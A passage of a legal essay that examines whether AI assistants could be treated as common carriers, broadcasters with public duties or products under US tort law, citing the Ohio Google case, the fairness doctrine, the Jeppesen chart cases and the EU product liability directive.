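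Thomas was describing what legislatures might do. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms*, Eugene Volokh reads him as largely rejecting the claim that platforms were already common carriers. Lawmakers took up the suggestion. A Texas legislator cited his concurrence at the start of debate on the state's platform law, and Florida relied on it in court.

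Judges on two federal appeals courts then disagreed about the doctrine. In May 2022 Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit wrote that social media platforms are not common carriers and that Florida could not make them carriers by statute. He reasoned that platforms require users to accept community standards, so they have never offered to transmit whatever anyone wants to say. That September Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, writing only for himself on this point, reached the opposite conclusion about a Texas law. He thought the platforms' terms were consistent with serving all comers because every user gets the same terms. Of the other two judges on his panel, one thought it unnecessary to decide the question and the other disagreed with him.

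When the Supreme Court vacated both rulings in *Moody*, the majority treated the platforms' main feeds as expression and did not mention common carriers. Justice Samuel Alito complained of this "conspicuous failure," Ray reports, and Thomas urged the lower courts to keep the doctrine in mind. CCIA (2025), one of the trade groups challenging the Texas law, argues in an amended complaint that *Moody* rejected the state's arguments outright, and that the remaining issue is whether enough of the law's applications are unconstitutional to strike down the whole statute. That reading is partisan but plausible for news feeds, because it is hard to see how a service can be both an expressive product and a neutral carrier. It is less plausible for direct messages, which Kagan left undecided.

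### Ohio tries to make Google a carrier

Ohio tested the theory on a product closer to an assistant. In June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier. He alleged that Google favored results that increased its own profits over those most useful to the public. In May 2022 the trial judge refused to dismiss the case. Yost's office celebrated the ruling in *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) as a sign that carrier law might apply.

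Ohio lost in August 2025. Judge James Schuck ruled that Google is not a common carrier because it selects at every stage what users will see, while a carrier does not select what it carries, according to MLex's *Google not a common carrier, Ohio state court judge rules* (2025). Yost appealed. At the hearing in April 2026, the presiding judge, Andrew King, noted that ChatGPT and Gemini also answer users' queries and asked whether a win for Ohio would expose their makers to regulation too, as Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reported.

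King's opinion for a three-judge panel, issued in June 2026, contains the most useful reasoning so far for judging whether an assistant could be a carrier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reprints long extracts from it. The test under Ohio common law is whether a business transports other people's property and offers to do so for everyone indifferently.

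On transport, Ohio had compared a search to a telephone call. King split the call into two legs, the query the user sends to Google and the results Google sends back. Even if Google had a duty to transmit the query faithfully, the state's complaint was about the results. Unlike a railroad, which carries freight that others made, Google builds the results page from its own index, using its own judgments of relevance, and the page did not exist before the user asked. King called this "curation and synthesis, not carriage."

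King also found that the usual remedy for carriers did not suit Google's search engine. Courts have traditionally policed carriers by asking whether their rates are reasonable, but Google charges searchers nothing, so a nondiscrimination order would have to govern the content and order of the results, which would trigger First Amendment scrutiny. Many assistants charge a subscription fee, which a court could review, but a reasonable fee would not help a user who complains that the assistant's answers are slanted.

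Other judges have agreed. In February 2026, a federal court in Virginia rejected a carrier claim against Google Search by a man who believed Google had suppressed his religious message. On Eric Goldman's blog, which had mocked the Ohio suit from the start, *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026) notes that search is moving from links toward AI-written overviews and jokes that those may be the subject of the next round of lawsuits. The Ohio ruling interprets one state's common law and does not bind other states, but its reasoning applies with more force to an assistant, because a search engine at least returns links to pages that other people wrote. Quoting the ruling could hurt developers in a libel case. If a generated answer is the company's own product, it becomes harder to argue that the answer was somebody else's information.

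### The competing tests

Ohio's two requirements are only one version of the law. Reid, drawing on the legal scholar Christopher Yoo, says courts have looked at whether a business affects the public interest, belongs to the transportation or communications industry, offers its services to the public, or has market power. An AI assistant fits each of these criteria to a different degree.

The case for carriage is strongest on *holding out*, which means offering to serve the public generally. Anyone who accepts the standard terms can open an account with the leading assistants, and their makers advertise them for almost every purpose. But developers also publish rules about what their assistants will refuse, so they offer to serve everyone without promising to produce whatever a customer requests. The test is also easy to escape. In 2017 two federal appeals judges defended the net neutrality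 rules then in force, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. They explained that the rules would not cover a provider that openly told customers it was filtering content. A developer could similarly avoid being treated as a carrier by announcing that it edits its assistant's outputs.

*Market power* is the test closest to Thomas's concern, and Texas used it in its statute, which declared the largest platforms common carriers because of their dominance. The test is too broad as a legal rule, because a town's only newspaper may have enormous power over local debate, and *Tornillo* still protects its editors. Ray would discard the test. He argues that before 1868, when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, American law recognized two separate classes of carrier, neither defined by dominance. One class offered to move people or physical goods for the public. The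 other had accepted a special privilege from the government, such as a legal monopoly or the power to take private land for its lines, and owed the public equal service in exchange. Railroads belonged to both classes, which helped later judges confuse them.

In Ray's view, social media platforms belong to neither class, and the same reasoning seems to exclude assistants, which do not move people or goods. A developer that trains a model with private money in buildings on land it bought has made no bargain with the state, though one that accepted public funding for its data centers would give the argument for carriage some basis.

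The *public interest* test comes from *Munn v. Illinois*, in which the Supreme Court let Illinois cap what Chicago's grain warehouses charged. The Court reasoned that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control. That description easily covers an assistant that answers medical and legal questions for millions of people, but it also covers a supermarket. By 1934, in *Nebbia v. New York*, the Court had conceded that the phrase meant little more than that the government had an adequate reason to regulate. King read *Munn* as permitting legislatures to act, not as authorizing judges to create new carriers on their own.

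Reid doubts that these tests form a body of law. Telegraphs, telephones, broadcasting and cable each had statutes written for their own circumstances, and he thinks that calling a company a common carrier usually signals an intention to regulate it. He calls the doctrine an "attractive nuisance," the legal term for a hazard that lures people in, such as an unfenced swimming pool. He proposes separating three questions that the phrase "common carrier" conflates: which companies a law covers, what it requires them to do, and whether the First Amendment allows it.

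A defender could reply that messy doctrines are common in law and that Thomas's worry about private control survives Reid's critique. Both points are true, but they are reasons for a legislature to write and defend a specific rule, not for a judge to assume that the word "carrier" has already settled the constitutional issue. Ray lists several ways courts might settle it. They could treat carriers as bound by the First Amendment like the government, hold that the duty to serve overrides carriers' speech rights, or let those rights prevail as they would for an ordinary business.

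### Selling access to a model

Volokh's positions suggest that carriage might work for hosting other people's posts. He defended Google's rankings as speech in the 2012 white paper, but he has also argued that the government may stop large social media platforms from discriminating by viewpoint. He reconciles the two by distinguishing hosting posts from recommending them. A company can therefore be a carrier in one activity and a speaker in another. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a privately owned utility, a regulated monopoly that had to sell power to everyone on its lines. The Supreme Court held that it could still keep a consumer group's material out of its newsletter.

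Renting out the model is the AI activity that most resembles selling power. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but a few large companies control the layers beneath them, including three that dominate cloud computing. An application usually reaches a proprietary model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A model owner that also sells its own application has a motive to give a rival slower service, a worse price or no access.

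Narechania and Sitaraman propose borrowing from the law of railroads and utilities. Under a nondiscrimination rule, the owner of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build) would have to serve all application makers, including its own application division, on similar terms. Equal access has to include equal pricing, since a company could otherwise exclude a rival by setting a price the rival can't afford. Railroads and other carriers used to publish price lists, called tariffs, and charge everyone the listed prices.

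Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that regulators find such rules hard to police, because someone has to audit how the company treats each customer, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. Structural separation is simpler. A 1906 law barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, which removed the temptation to favor their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman think the most useful equivalent would be to separate cloud computing from the businesses above it. The analogy with carriage is also strongest at the cloud layer, since a cloud company sells computing power whatever the customer does with it, much as a utility sells electricity.

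Telephone history offers some evidence that access rules can help. Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, describes how AT&T once forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines. After regulators began lifting the ban in 1968, the number of equipment makers nearly doubled within a few years, and new products such as answering machines and computer modems followed. In 1982 AT&T's local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from its manufacturing arm. In 1986, after AT&T was broken up, they bought 58 percent from it. Lawrence, who was policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, warns that model developers could use restrictive licenses much as AT&T used its ban.

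He also notes that the comparison fails because a model produces content, while a telephone network only carries it. Equal access to a model therefore means equal treatment of customers and doesn't change the model's tendencies. Two hardware chains could pay the same price for the same model and both receive the false accusation against the roofer. A nondiscrimination duty at this level would require the developer to serve everyone, as a carrier must, but the developer would have no good claim to a carrier's immunity because its model would still produce the text.

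Safety concerns make the duty harder to apply. A developer might refuse to supply a company that builds romantic chatbots for children, or cut off one whose users keep asking for help with weapons. A well-written rule would allow this, since equal terms can include strict terms. But a developer could also cite safety when its real purpose is to hurt a competitor, and a regulator would have to determine the true reason. A workable rule might require the developer to publish its conditions in advance, apply them to its own applications, and give reasons when it cuts a customer off.

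### Agents that pass on a message

Some assistants now act as agents, carrying out tasks such as sending email or posting reviews, and the carrier analogy can fit some of their individual outputs. If the homeowner dictates a review saying that the roofer took a deposit and never came back, and the agent posts those words unchanged, the agent has only delivered the homeowner's message. But if the homeowner asks for something stronger and the agent adds that the roofer has a criminal record, the agent has written part of the message itself. Many requests will fall in between, because people use assistants to improve what they write. A developer that wanted a carrier's protection would be wise to keep a record of what the user dictated and what the agent sent.

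Courts extended the telephone company's protection to email before assistants existed. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), an impostor opened accounts with Prodigy, an online service, in a teenage boy's name and sent a threatening message. New York's highest court held that Prodigy was not the message's publisher, for much the same reasons that had protected the telephone company in *Anderson*. Prodigy thus received a carrier's protection without a carrier's general duty to accept every customer.

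Efforts to impose the duty to serve have had less success. The Republican National Committee accused Google of sending its emails to Gmail users' spam folders for a short period each month in 2022. California's statute defines a common carrier to include a business that offers to carry messages, so the claim had a better textual basis than Ohio's. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless affirmed the claim's dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling that sets no precedent. The judges called email an "imperfect fit" for the law of carriers and passengers. They reasoned that even if Google did carry the emails, filtering was a service to Gmail's users, and the committee was not one of them.

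The distinction will matter when agents deal with one another. An agent that discards sales pitches from its user's incoming mail is working for the recipient, so the sender would have the same problem as the committee. A paying user would have a better claim if their agent refused to send a lawful message because the developer disliked its politics. That user has asked for delivery, and the developer can't easily say that the message is its own expression. The Ninth Circuit also worried, when considering a separate negligence claim, that liability would discourage useful spam filtering. Requiring agents to deliver everything would have the same drawback, since they would have to send their users' scams too.

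### Broadcasting: an editor with public duties

American broadcasting offers a middle position between carriage and editorial freedom. For much of the twentieth century, broadcasters chose their own programs, as newspapers choose their articles, but owed duties to the public that newspapers did not. In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress provided that broadcasters were not common carriers but required them to obtain licenses, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) granted if doing so served the public interest.

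The most ambitious duty was the fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in 1949. A station had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a fair hearing, but it could decide how to do so. Under a related rule, if a broadcast on such an issue attacked someone's honesty or character, the station had to notify that person and offer time to reply.

In 1964 a small Pennsylvania station aired a talk by a preacher, Billy James Hargis, who accused the journalist Fred Cook of dishonesty and communist sympathies. Cook asked for free time to answer, the station wanted him to pay, and the FCC sided with Cook. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), without dissent. Its main reason was *spectrum scarcity*. Two stations on one frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so the government has to decide who may broadcast, and many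 more people want licenses than can have them. The Court thought it fair to treat a licensee as something like a trustee for everyone the government had turned away. It also put the rights of the audience above those of the broadcaster. *Red Lion* is an awkward precedent for people who use the listener's right to resist regulation, because the Court used that right to justify it.

Five years after upholding the broadcast rule in *Red Lion*, the Court struck down a very similar right of reply for newspapers in *Tornillo*, without mentioning the earlier case. The constitutionality of the broadcast rule therefore depended on the medium.

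A right of reply would suit assistants badly in any case. When a station attacks someone on the air, a reply on the same station reaches roughly the same audience. But the false accusation against the roofer reaches one homeowner in a private conversation, and the next homeowner may get a different answer. The roofer can't reply to statements he never hears about, and notifying everyone an assistant criticizes would reveal what users had asked. The general duty of balance could apply more easily, since a developer can train a model to describe both sides of a controversy, but someone would have to decide which questions have two sides.

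That difficulty contributed to the doctrine's end. In *Red Lion* the Court had dismissed as speculative the fear that the doctrine would lead stations to avoid controversial subjects, but it said it would reconsider if experience proved otherwise. The FCC concluded in 1985 that the doctrine was having that effect, and that new outlets had made it unnecessary. President Reagan vetoed a bill to preserve it in 1987, and the FCC stopped enforcing it that summer. The personal attack rule survived until a court ordered its repeal in 2000. Equal-opportunity rules for political candidates remain in force and are a small version of the carrier's bargain. A station that lets one candidate use its airtime must give rivals the same chance and may not censor what they say. In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court therefore held that a station was not liable for a candidate's libel.

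### Children, cable and the internet

A separate line of cases allowed the government to restrict what broadcasters said. One afternoon in 1973, a New York radio station played George Carlin's comic monologue about "filthy words", and a father who had heard it with his young son complained. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the FCC could penalize the broadcast even though it was not legally obscene. The majority emphasized that radio can bring unwanted material into the home and that even children too young to read can hear it.

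An assistant intrudes less than a radio does because it waits for its user to begin, but the other half of the reasoning fits rather well. A child who can't find or understand a book on suicide methods can ask an assistant. In the long conversation, the assistant led the user in a direction he did not choose.

The Supreme Court refused to extend the broadcast rules to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Congress had made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online or to display it where they could see it. The Court struck down those provisions because they would have suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The government could not rely on *Red Lion*, because the internet had no shortage of room, or on *Pacifica*, because people rarely come across online material by accident. In 2025 the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas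 law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, so *Reno* doesn't rule out every protection for children. But if an AI developer's output is speech, *Reno* means that the developer starts with much the same protection as a newspaper.

Cable television produced a compromise that may be more useful. A 1992 law made cable companies carry local broadcast stations, which Congress feared they would otherwise drop. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court held that *Red Lion* did not apply, because cable had no comparable scarcity. But it applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, because the law required cable companies to carry a type of station regardless of what the station said. The Court also thought it important that a cable company, unlike a newspaper, can block its customers' access to competitors because it owns the wire into the house. After further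 fact-finding, the Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four.

*Turner* would most help AI rules about access, such as a law requiring a model's owner to sell to rival application makers, or a phone maker to let customers install a competing assistant. Those laws would not depend on what any assistant says. *Turner* would not help a law requiring balanced answers about immigration, because that law would depend on the content of the answers.

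### Whether concentration can replace scarcity

Supporters of public duties for assistants might argue that cost now limits the number of leading models, as radio interference once limited the number of broadcasters. Very few companies can afford to train such a model. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* cites an estimate of about $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and argues that such fixed costs push the market toward concentration even if no company behaves badly. The variety of assistants may also mislead users. A hundred assistants with different names can run on three models, and a slant in one model then appears in every product built on it.

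The economic premise is uncertain. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the small Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or exceeded American companies' performance with a fraction of their resources. Lawrence notes that telephone networks also require enormous investment, yet the United States has several competing mobile operators. Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that chatbots compete with one another and with every other source of information, and that enough competition can reduce bias, misinformation and harmful content without direct controls on output. He makes exceptions for privacy and copyright, which he thinks the market handles less well.

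Zhang's argument is more convincing for political slant than for individual errors. A user who distrusts an assistant's account of an election can read a newspaper or open a rival product, but the parent who is told the wrong dose sees no reason to doubt it and gives the medicine.

Even if the market were as concentrated as the critics say, precedent weighs against treating concentration as a substitute for spectrum scarcity. In *Tornillo*, the Court struck down a right-of-reply law for newspapers despite arguments about local monopoly. In *Turner*, the government argued that a dysfunctional market could justify the looser broadcast standard, and the Court answered that the standard rests on the physical limits of the radio spectrum, not on economics. The distinction is sensible because scarcity meant that the government was already choosing the speakers, so attaching conditions to its choice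 was a smaller step. Nobody needs an allotted frequency to offer an assistant. The parallel with broadcasting becomes closer to the extent that a government decides which models a company may release, though that would also raise the fear that officials were using that power to influence what the models say.

Concentration can still count as evidence under *Turner*. A government defending an access rule could try to show that a particular company controls a bottleneck, for instance because its assistant is built into most phones and users can't replace it. That would help justify opening the bottleneck, but not telling the company what its assistant should say about politics.

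### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US federal government has adopted a neutrality rule for the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that the model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of a dogma to keep out.

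Agencies must write these principles into their contracts, and if a vendor loses a contract for breaking them, the agency can charge it for removing its system. The order also offers vendors a milder way to comply, which is to be open about a model's ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

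The order has a similar aim to the fairness doctrine but a different legal basis. A government that buys a product can usually specify what it wants. An agency that orders a neutral briefing tool is not censoring the developer, just as a school board does not censor publishers when it picks a textbook. The order draws this line too, stating that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. If Congress imposed the same principles on every assistant, a court that treated output as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny, and the law would be harder to defend if it named one side's ideas as the example of bias.

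The Constitution also limits how the government can use its purchasing power. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court objected that the rule controlled what the groups said outside the program the government was paying for. By that reasoning, an agency can require neutral answers from the model it rents but can't require the same of the developer's consumer assistant.

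In practice the effects may spread without any such demand. Training is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts may prefer to train one model that satisfies the government and sell it to everybody. It could also keep its general model and give agencies a version with a different system prompt, which would confine the change to federal users. The developer chooses between these options, and it can also reject the purchasing terms, losing the federal government's business but still selling the same assistant to everyone else. A broadcaster that defied the fairness doctrine risked losing the license it needed to broadcast at all.

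## The case for product behavior

American courts developed product liability law largely for people who lack the power to bargain with sellers. Supporters of the product view would extend it to AI assistants. A parent asking an assistant about fever medicine lacks that power, unlike a federal agency that can write conditions into its purchase contract. Supporters point out that a developer designs, tests, advertises and earns money from the system. The developer can also make it safer by retraining the model, adding a filter or postponing a release, while the user can only decide whether to believe the answer. They conclude that the developer should pay when the system fails in a way the developer could have foreseen.

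Plaintiffs' groups emphasize incentives. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represented the mother in *Garcia*, argues that strong product liability makes companies consider safety throughout design, not only after something has gone wrong. In a one-page summary of their liability bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley say that AI companies often neglect safety to reach the market quickly.

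Tort scholars developed the theory long before chatbots existed. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Others stressed that a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a home power tool that injured its user. It wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the injured are "powerless to protect themselves."

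A developer can easily spread the cost of one child's hospital stay over millions of subscriptions. Calabresi's test supports the parent less clearly, because the parent could easily have read the label on the medicine bottle. Supporters can answer that people use assistants so that they don't have to look things up, and that developers encourage this.

### What counts as a product

Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, qualify if they are distributed and used in a way that is similar enough to tangible property. Services do not qualify. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, writes the Restatements to summarize the law. They are not binding until a court adopts them, which courts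 often do.

An assistant is intangible, so a plaintiff would rely on the comparison with electricity. Like a power company, a developer supplies the same thing to millions of customers on standard terms. The comparison is weaker for the output, which consists of words and differs between customers.

Some judges care more about the purpose of strict liability than about the definition of "product." Gates (1985), writing for a California appeals court in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co*, agreed with an earlier Illinois decision that courts should consider the policies behind strict liability "rather than ... focus on the dictionary definition." He concluded that a printed chart for pilots was a product because strict liability exists to protect defenseless victims and spread the cost of compensating them.

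### How a plaintiff proves a defect

The facts of *Fluor* show how the tests for a defect work. On a snowy night in December 1972, a business jet approaching an airport in northern New York at about 2,140 feet struck Johnson Hill, which rises to 2,257 feet, killing everyone aboard. The airport chart, made by Jeppesen, left out Johnson Hill and showed a nearby hill of 1,991 feet, which the jet would have cleared.

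A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable for it no matter how careful it was. A court might well treat a model's error rate as part of its design instead, because the same model produces both good and bad answers, and nothing is broken in the copy that gave a parent the wrong dose. The wrong dose still resembles a manufacturing defect in that OpenAI's published rules describe wrong dosages as execution errors, and one parent may receive a bad answer while the next receives a good one.

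California has two tests for a *design defect*, and a plaintiff can use either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. An assistant that recommends a tenfold overdose of a common medicine probably fails this test. But California's courts later confined the test to failures that people can judge from everyday experience, and ordinary consumers have no settled idea of how often a language model should be wrong.

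Under the other test, which compares risk with utility, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The relevant factors are how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design is feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would be. Gates thought Jeppesen could have added Johnson Hill to the chart easily and at negligible cost. He accepted that an overcrowded chart can be dangerous, but saw no sign that one more hill would have overcrowded this one.

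The comparison for an assistant might run as follows, with invented numbers. Parents ask it 10 million dosage questions a year, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, which makes 100 dangerous answers. Checking every answer against a table approved by pharmacists would prevent 90 of them. If each dangerous answer causes an average of $50,000 in harm, the yearly benefit of the check is

90 × $50,000 = $4.5 million

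The check costs $2 million a year to run. It also blocks 100,000 correct answers by mistake, which costs each of those parents about $10 in time and trouble. The yearly cost is therefore

$2 million + (100,000 × $10) = $3 million

On these figures, the assistant is defective without the check. Real juries seldom get such precise numbers, and the value of the blocked answers would be especially hard to estimate.

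States differ on who has the burden of proof in design-defect cases. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. The Restatement's rule is harder for people who sue over assistants, because only the developer can retrain the model and measure the result.

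Sometimes the developer has already run the comparison. Anthropic, for example, found that its default system prompt made a model behave much better in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the product in the long conversation had no such prompt, the user's family could point to the prompt as an inexpensive existing alternative. They would still have to show that it would probably have prevented his injury.

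A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate *warnings or instructions*. Many assistants carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. That may not be enough to warn a parent if the developer knows the assistant is especially prone to getting doses wrong. Even a good warning usually doesn't excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out.

### Mushrooms and flight charts

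The main obstacle to all of these claims is the rule that ideas and words are not products. The best-known decision on this rule concerns *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In 1988, two enthusiasts relied on the book to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued G. P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States.

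Sneed (1991) ruled for the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He reasoned that the paper and print in a book of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, but the ideas and expression are not. He conceded that strict liability may discourage some useful inventions, but he thought discouraging authors would be much worse.

The plaintiffs suggested limiting strict liability to books that teach readers how to do something dangerous. Sneed saw no clear line between a book on exercising properly and one on living a good life. Other courts had also rejected claims over a remedy for constipation in a nursing textbook, a science project in a school textbook and a diet book whose reader died of complications.

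Yet several courts had treated Jeppesen's charts as products. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the chart indicated that the airport at Martinsburg, West Virginia, had a full instrument landing system. According to LexPlug's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co*, the airport had only a beam for horizontal guidance and no vertical guidance. A pilot relying on the chart flew into a ridge, and all three people aboard died.

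*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) arose from a plane crash near Cold Bay, Alaska. Jeppesen had drawn the chart at issue from data supplied by the Federal Aviation Administration, as *Spatial Products* (2008) explains, but the Ninth Circuit still treated the chart as Jeppesen's product. If a court accepted the comparison with charts, a developer that blamed a wrong dose on a website its assistant had read could expect a similar ruling.

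A product can be defective because of how it presents information, even if the information is correct. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, which followed a 1964 crash near Las Vegas, the figures on the approach chart were correct. But the chart's two drawings of the approach appeared to share a scale, although one covered five times the distance of the other. The trial judge found the chart defective under the risk-utility test (the ruling is on Casemine, a legal database). The Ninth Circuit also treated the chart as a product, but it reversed the judgment against Jeppesen.

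Sneed had to explain why his own court treated charts differently from mushroom guides. He called charts "highly technical tools" and compared them to a compass, which can lead someone over a cliff. He thought a mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also resemble a chart. Plaintiffs suing over AI outputs can quote that remark, but Sneed didn't need it to decide the case, and in 1991 he was presumably not thinking of software that writes text.

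The chart cases are not universally accepted either. The Restatement's commentary approves of the decisions about books, but suggests that courts should treat an error in a chart as a misrepresentation rather than a product defect.

### Which one a dosage answer resembles

Suppose three parents get the same wrong dose. One reads it in a home medical guide, one gets it from a dosing calculator after typing in the child's weight, and one gets it from an AI assistant. *Winter* would almost certainly defeat a strict liability claim over the medical guide. The calculator looks like Sneed's example of software that fails at its task, so the parent who used it has a fairly good argument.

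The assistant's answer is much like the calculator's. It responds to a narrow factual question, anyone with a reliable source can show that it is wrong, and the parent acts on it at once. In one of the textbook cases that Sneed cites, the court reasoned that people use a book by reading it, and that reading had not hurt the student. That reasoning fits the assistant's answer less well, because the parent asked for a dose in order to give it.

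But the same assistant also writes poems and discusses how to live a good life. A ruling that treated all its output as a product would threaten speech in the way Sneed feared. Limiting the ruling to dosages would require a court to draw the line he refused to draw for books. That may be easier with an assistant, since the court can examine a particular question and answer instead of classifying a whole book. Even so, the parent who used an assistant would have to explain why a dosage in its answer should be treated differently from the same dosage in a nursing textbook.

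The best explanation is that the developer built the assistant that produced the wrong dose. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom guide, and Sneed relied on that limited role when he held that the publisher had no duty to check the contents. A developer has much more influence over its assistant's answers than Putnam had over the guide. On balance, the wrong dose is closer to the charts than to the mushroom guide, though a court that followed *Winter* strictly could decide otherwise.

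The long conversation is harder to compare with a chart because it contains no single figure that a pharmacist could correct, and much of the harm comes from tone and encouragement. The family would do better to identify a fault in the system's design, such as the lack of any way to detect that a user's condition is getting worse.

Behavior rules might help plaintiffs in either case. Under Jeppesen's production manual, staff were supposed to show the highest points when a chart had no room for all of them. Gates used the manual as evidence that leaving out Johnson Hill violated the company's own design standards. A lawyer could use a developer's published rules in the same way. The developer would reply that Jeppesen's staff could follow an instruction, whereas training a model on a rule only makes it more likely to comply.

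### Product or service

Developers can also argue that an assistant is a service, because the user receives no copy of the model and the company can change it overnight. McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, notes that sellers of software as a service have typically been less exposed to liability than sellers of products.

Jeppesen tried the same argument in *Saloomey*. The court accepted that an architect who draws plans for one client may be providing a service, but it held that Jeppesen, which mass-produced its charts and sold them to the public, had to bear the cost of defects. An assistant has features of both, because the developer makes one model for everybody and the model composes each answer for one person. The comparison with mass production works well if the plaintiff complains about something all users share, such as the training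 or a missing safety check, but less well if the complaint is about one peculiar answer.

The judge in *Garcia* took roughly this approach at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, report that she treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design rather than its ideas or expression. The mother's lawyers read the decision more broadly. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they list as one takeaway that the language model itself is a product.

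Plaintiffs can also reply that they don't need to show the assistant is a product, because negligence law covers careless services as well as careless manufacturing. A plumber who carelessly floods a kitchen has to pay for the damage even though plumbing is not a product. A parent could argue that a reasonable company would have tested its assistant on children's medicine doses before offering it to the public.

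This reply is largely right, but a plaintiff who can't claim strict liability can lose the case as a result. In *Fluor*, the jury found that Jeppesen had not been negligent and attributed all of the negligence to the flight crew. The appeals court nevertheless sent the case back because the jury had never considered strict liability. A jury deciding negligence judges how the company behaved, while a jury deciding strict liability judges the chart, which can be dangerous even if the company was careful. Similarly, a careful developer can release a model that sometimes gives dangerous doses.

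The mushroom hunters also failed to establish the duty of care that negligence requires. Sneed refused to make publishers investigate the accuracy of their books, although he noted that a publisher may take on that burden voluntarily. He cited a case against the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its seal of approval on a product. A developer that promotes its assistant as a source of reliable health advice would take a comparable risk.

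### The European Union settles most of the question

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and explicitly includes AI systems. It covers software that customers use over the internet, so calling an assistant a cloud service would not exempt it. It applies whether or not the user pays, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

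The directive took effect in December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It applies to products put on the market after that date. A 1985 directive, whose definition of a product does not mention software, still governs earlier products. A substantial update counts as a new product from the day of the change, so a product launched before the deadline can later come under the new directive.

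A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including the predictable behavior of children, and how any ability to keep learning affects the product. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm caused by that behavior.

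The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence from the company, and if the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

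The preamble raises the same problem as *Winter*, because it states that information is not a product and that liability therefore does not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled this way about print in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when its columnist had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

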